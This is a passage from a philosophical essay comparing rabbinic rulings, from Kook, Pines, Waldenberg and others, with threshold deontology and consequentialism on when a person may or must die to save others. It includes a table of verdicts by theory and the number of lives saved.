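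Halperin reports that some scholars explain this by the infinite value of each life. He compares it with a result in set theory, that a line of length *a* has as many points as a line of length 2*a*. But the longer line is still twice as long, so the comparison gives no reason to measure lives in the way that makes one equal to many. If each life had infinite value, someone with one rope would also have no reason to throw it to a raft with five people on it rather than to a lone swimmer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection to philosophers who say that harms to separate people cannot be added up. They can't explain why it is better to turn the trolley from five workers onto one, or what would be wrong with turning it from one onto five.

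Kook had a better explanation. He agreed that several lives seem to matter more than one, but called this a common-sense estimate, because for all we know a particular person is worth as much as the whole group. Jewish courts may not put anyone to death on an estimate. Maimonides would acquit a man if witnesses saw him chase his victim into a ruin and then found him there with a dripping sword, but nobody saw the blow. Kook thought that choosing a person to die for the others is like passing a death sentence, so it needs a certainty that nobody has. A volunteer asks only what he may do with his own life, and common sense is good enough for that kind of question.

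The Tosefta makes an exception if the attackers name the person they want, as when King David's general demanded the rebel Sheba son of Bichri and the besieged townspeople threw his head over the wall. Early rabbis disagreed about whether the named person must also deserve death. A seventeenth-century rabbi, Efrayim haKohen of Vilna, at first took the exception as proof that many lives outweigh one. He later changed his mind, reasoning that the named person would have died with everyone else, so the exception would apply even if only two people were in danger. Some philosophers similarly distinguish causing a death from hastening one that is about to happen anyway. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a rescuer may cut the rope to a falling climber who would otherwise drag him down too.

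The Chazon Ish thought that one might perhaps be allowed to turn aside an arrow flying towards several people, even if it would then kill one person. His reason was that turning an arrow is by its nature an act of rescue, while handing somebody to killers is not. According to one account, he was thinking of a bus driver who lost his brakes, steered away from a group of people, and died when the bus overturned. If so, the driver turned the danger onto himself, as Thomson's bystander could have done.

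At least one rabbi during the Holocaust decided a question of this kind by considering how many people might survive. Westreich reports that in October 1941 the Germans ordered the Jewish council of the Kovno ghetto to assemble all the Jews, and the leaders knew that many would die. After seventeen hours of thought, the city's rabbi, Avraham Shapira-Kahana, told them to comply so that part of the community might live. The Nazis murdered about ten thousand of the ghetto's nearly thirty thousand people. Most other rabbis whose views survive rejected cooperation.

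### One person, several people, a people

The rabbis disagree more about people who volunteer to die. Maimonides wrote that anyone who lets himself be killed when the law does not require it commits a capital offence. Karo reported that many authorities instead count it to the person's credit.

Even on Maimonides's view, Kook was unsure whether one may die to save a single other person. In one place he took the verse "live by them" to concern everyone's life, not only that of the person deciding, so someone who dies in a rescue has not broken it, because the other person lives. Elsewhere he thought Maimonides relied on a different reason the Talmud gives for saving lives, that one should break one Sabbath for a man so that he can keep many others. On this reading Maimonides would forbid the sacrifice, because the volunteer would die and keep no more Sabbaths. The same reasoning seems to allow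 it when the volunteer saves ten people, who will keep far more Sabbaths than he would have.

Kook permitted a person to give up his life to save several others. His colleague Rabbi Pines, with whom he exchanged long letters on the subject, forbade even that. But both thought that an individual must give up his life if the entire Jewish people is in danger. Kook based this duty on a court's power to depart from the ordinary law in an emergency, while Pines based it on the ordinary law itself.

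Kook also thought that numbers might create a duty in one unusual case. A tyrant wants to crush an infant by throwing a man onto it. Medieval commentators held that the man need not die resisting, because he does nothing himself and the infant's blood is no redder than his. If there are several infants, Kook thought the man might have to die instead, but he added that the question needed more study.

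On the whole, Kook permits a volunteer to die if this saves enough people, but requires it only to save the whole Jewish people. A person may therefore die to save a ship with a thousand passengers from fifty countries or a village of two hundred Jews, but doesn't have to. Lod was also only a town, but Abraham says that some authorities learned from it that a community is different, and he recalls Waldenberg as one of them. Abraham admits that the sources give only indirect support for distinguishing a public from a large number of individuals.

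The rule may depend on numbers after all. The Talmud lets people put out a piece of hot metal in a public street on the Sabbath, even though the metal would only injure someone, and some early authorities treated injury to the public as equivalent to danger to life. Saul Israeli explained such rulings by arguing that in a large population, a small loss to everyone will kill somebody, such as a sick man who needs better food. A consequentialist would reason the same way, since a one-in-a-thousand danger to each of 10,000 people means ten expected deaths. Expected deaths alone don't explain why only a threat to the whole people creates a duty, but if a people dies out, its language and religion may die with it, and a consequentialist can count those losses too.

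### Soldiers

An army can't work if every soldier may put his own life first. Eisen (2020), in *Israel's Army*, describes the problem this caused for religious Zionists when Israel needed to draft soldiers, since Jews usually don't have to obey a commandment at the risk of their lives. Eisen explains that the rabbis didn't propose a volunteer army, because that might have put the country's existence at risk.

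Kook had already answered that "live by them" does not apply to war, because the laws for the public differ from those for individuals. So soldiers must be willing to enter danger even when the risk to them exceeds the chance of rescuing anyone. Waldenberg went further and held that "your life comes first" doesn't apply in war either. The rabbinical judge Yitzhak Grossman reports in *Living Dangerously* (2021) that Waldenberg obliged a soldier to risk his life for a comrade who lies wounded in view of the enemy and will certainly die if nobody moves him.

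Waldenberg's precedents show that soldiers may face death for their king, but not that they must face it for one another. Meir Eisenstadter had ruled that a man who took payment to serve in a conscript's place was not committing suicide, since otherwise King David could not have fought so many wars of choice. Berlin held that a king may start such a war even though many Jews will die in it. The Talmud says that a kingdom is not punished for killing one person in six, and medieval commentators applied this to wars of choice. Grossman says that Waldenberg never fully explained why soldiers must face death for one another, and finds it unclear whether the duty extends to rescuing civilians.

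The precedents also have little to do with the number of lives saved. A king may fight a war of choice for territory or wealth, even if it saves nobody. If Pines is right, a man may die to expand his king's territory but not to save a boatload of his neighbours. An act consequentialist will find this absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

Waldenberg's duty is easier to defend given Grossman's point that soldiers depend on each other. Suppose four men would each run a 30 per cent risk of dying to fetch one wounded comrade. The expected loss is 1.2 lives, so an act consequentialist would leave him there. But an army whose members know that someone will come for them may hold together better and lose fewer men overall, and a rule consequentialist can defend the duty on that ground. The duty might even cover Roi Klein, since Waldenberg wrote that soldiers are obliged to sacrifice themselves to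 save each other, although he had in mind a rescuer who might well live, and Klein could hardly have hoped to survive. If it does, Klein did what the law required, though most of his admirers think he did more.

### Two thresholds

A threshold constraint is one that gives way when enough is at stake. Rawling, in *Deontology*, defines it as a ban on certain kinds of acts "but only up to a certain threshold". Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, is a leading defender of such constraints. In the standard example, you may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but you may do it to save a thousand if the threshold is somewhere in between. Past the threshold, consequences determine what you may do. Some versions set one fixed level of disaster for every constraint. In others the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes much less to justify stepping on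 a snail than stepping on a baby. Absolutists reject thresholds, as Kant did when he refused to excuse Curtius for the sake of Rome.

People usually discuss thresholds for prohibitions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a permission to favour oneself can have a threshold too. Self-sacrifice can therefore have two thresholds. At some number of lives, a ban on dying for others no longer applies and the sacrifice becomes permissible. At some larger number, the permission to save oneself also ends and the sacrifice becomes a duty.

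With two thresholds, the sacrifice of Urmson's soldier no longer goes straight from forbidden to required, as it did with one. After the ban on jumping lifts, his option to favour himself can still allow him to take cover, so between the two numbers he may do either.

One can state this as a rule about how heavily people may count their own lives. Let L be the lowest weight a person may give to their own life, measured in other people's lives, and H the highest. If everyone has the same number of years left and the rescue is sure to work, dying to save n people is

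- permissible if n ≥ L,
- required if n > H.

Act consequentialism requires people to give their own lives the same weight as anyone else's. Scheffler's multiplier, if set at 10, lets them count their own lives anywhere from one to ten times. A ban on self-sacrifice that lifts when three lives can be saved requires people to count their own lives at least three times. Under an absolute ban, people may not give up their lives to save any number of others.

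The table gives the verdicts on someone whose sacrifice means certain death, who would otherwise survive, and who is not at war. The ban with a threshold lifts at three lives and also uses the tenfold multiplier.

| | 1 life | 2 lives | 5 lives | 1,000 lives | A whole people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act consequentialism | Optional | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Tenfold multiplier | Optional | Optional | Optional | Required | Required |
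| Absolute ban | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ban with a threshold | Forbidden | Forbidden | Optional | Required | Required |
| Kook | Unclear | Probably optional | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Pines | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |

Kook's view is less demanding than Scheffler's multiplier rule, because it lets someone refuse to die for a thousand strangers and Scheffler's rule does not. Pines thinks a sacrifice is either wrong or a duty, so he can praise the brothers at Lod only by arguing that they were themselves under threat or that all Jews were in danger.

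### Is the line arbitrary?

Larry Alexander, who co-wrote the encyclopedia's article with Moore, is one of the main critics of thresholds. He and others ask why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. Nobody has derived a number from anything more basic, and the table's figure of three lives is no better justified than four would be.

A defender of a threshold can say that many real differences have no sharp edge. Nobody can name the hair whose loss makes a man bald, but some men are bald. Perhaps dying for one other person is clearly wrong, dying for a thousand is clearly right, and for some numbers in between there is no fact about which it is. This is a fair answer to someone who denies that any threshold exists, but it is less help to a person who has to decide, and a rabbi or a hospital committee can't give a vague ruling.

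When it is unclear whether a self-sacrifice would save enough people to be justified, a natural approach is to let the volunteer decide. If the threshold is really four and she dies to save three, she has made a mistake with her own life, whereas someone who made the same mistake about torture would be making it with someone else's.

Kook's duty depends on a difference in kind, so it avoids the question of why a thousand lives would be enough and nine hundred would not. But it remains unclear how much of a people must be in danger. Half of it would presumably be enough and Lod alone presumably would not, but it would be hard to say where between them the duty begins.

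### One more person in the tunnel

Alexander has a sharper objection. Suppose the threshold for killing an innocent person is a thousand lives and 999 people are in danger. You may not kill him, but if you drag one more person into danger, a thousand lives are at stake, and you may kill him and save them all. It seems perverse that endangering another person should make the killing permissible.

The same thing happens in the tunnel if a ban on dying for others lifts once three lives are at stake. With two people trapped, the passer-by must stay outside. If a friend of theirs runs in to join them, the passer-by may close the gate and drown.

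A defender of the threshold can add a rule that people who create a danger in order to reach it don't count, much as a man who provokes a fight loses some of his right to defend himself. This rule doesn't cover a stranger who wanders into the tunnel by chance, so the defender has to accept that one arrival changes the verdict for everybody. That is uncomfortable, though it is true of every rule with a cut-off. One arrival can also change a consequentialist's verdict, since a second trapped stranger turns an optional sacrifice into a duty, but the consequentialist can explain why one more person makes the difference.

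It is also unclear how to count lives once the threshold has passed. Suppose five people are trapped in one place and a sixth in another, and one rescuer can die to save the five while another can die to save the sixth. If outcomes alone decide as soon as three lives are at stake, the second rescuer may go in, although the ban would have stopped her if the sixth person had been the only one trapped. It seems better to count how many people each death saves. That makes the sacrifice of the brothers of Lod harder to defend, because the Romans might have been satisfied with one murderer. If so, one brother's death saved nobody, and even a consequentialist who admires the confession would have wanted only one brother to confess.

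### Splitting the risk

Most rescuers risk death but don't face certain death, and when a rule limits that risk, people may be tempted to divide a large risk into smaller ones that each meet the limit. Radbaz, as Westreich reads him, did not require a rescue unless the rescuer would probably survive. Suppose a man repeatedly goes back into a burning building, with a 5 per cent risk of dying each time. Each trip is well within the limit, but his chance of surviving fourteen trips is 0.95^14, or about 49 per cent, so a plan to make all fourteen exceeds it.

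Judging the plan as a whole seems right, but then the total number of people saved has to count too. If the man brings one person out on every trip he survives, he can expect to save nearly ten lives, with about an even chance of dying himself. A limit based only on the risk to him will stop him around the thirteenth trip, but one that weighs that risk against the number he saves won't stop him there.

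People can also divide a risk among themselves. A hundred citizens of Lod might have drawn lots to decide who would confess. Each would have accepted a 1 per cent risk, about the level some ethicists allow in research, yet one of them would certainly have died. Jewish authorities disagree about whether a group may draw lots when attackers demand a victim without saying whom. Melamed cites one who allows it and others who forbid it without guidance from God.

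If the ban concerns only what each person risks, the lottery is a way around it, but only until the draw. The loser then faces certain death, and if nobody may accept certain death for others, he may not go through with it. It is hard to see how his earlier agreement could bind him to do something forbidden. Splitting the risk works better when nobody finds out in advance who will die, as when a hundred men cross a minefield together. A defender of the ban then has to decide whether to judge the crossing by the small risk to each man or by the near certainty that somebody will die. Challenge trials raised the same choice, and a threshold doesn't settle it.

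### Does a threshold turn into consequentialism?

Critics also say that a sliding threshold is really a form of consequentialism, since it permits and forbids the same acts as a theory that adds up outcomes with extra weight on what the agent does. For example, a ban on self-sacrifice that lifts when three lives can be saved has the same effect as counting one's own death as three.

The resemblance is only partial. Each person has to give the extra weight to their own death and to nobody else's, so a bystander who compares the outcomes impartially will rank them differently from the volunteer. When L is lower than H, people may choose any weight between the two, which leaves many sacrifices optional, whereas an act consequentialist allows a choice only between equally good outcomes. Someone who accepts the two thresholds therefore keeps the part of common opinion that consequentialists find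 hardest to explain, but must rely on two numbers with no deeper justification.

### Should the line be lower for oneself?

Someone who gives up her own life has agreed to it, unlike the surgeon's healthy patient, so her act, even if wrong, lacks one of the things that make killing the patient wrong. If the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, it should be lower for her. If lack of consent was the only objection to killing the patient, her threshold might be zero.

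The rabbis who praise the brothers hold that nobody may choose a victim from the group to save the rest, but a member of the group may offer himself. In *Be Killed Rather Than Transgress*, Abraham warns that a person's being allowed to give himself up for the public doesn't show that the public may take somebody else.

But consent lowers the threshold only if consent matters to the rule. If the body is a loan from God, as Waldenberg thought, killing a willing person and killing an unwilling one may be equally serious wrongs against God. Rabbis who think so need another reason to apply a less strict rule to volunteers. Kook's point about death sentences is one, because it depends on who decides and how sure they must be, and doesn't require that people own their lives.

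Consent is also less reliable where a whole town wants somebody to volunteer. The Palestinian Talmud tells a story about Ulla bar Koshav, who was wanted by the Romans and hid in Lod with Rabbi Yehoshua ben Levi. Soldiers surrounded the town and threatened to destroy it. The rabbi could have argued that the law allowed the town to hand over a man the Romans had named, but he went to Ulla and persuaded him to give himself up. The prophet Elijah, who used to visit the rabbi, stopped coming. After the rabbi had fasted several times, Elijah returned and asked whether he should show himself to informers. The rabbi said that he had followed the law, and Elijah answered that this was not the way of the pious.

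Ulla would probably have died with the town if he had refused, so he gave up very little. Even so, Elijah rebuked the rabbi for persuading him to go, though he did not criticize Ulla.
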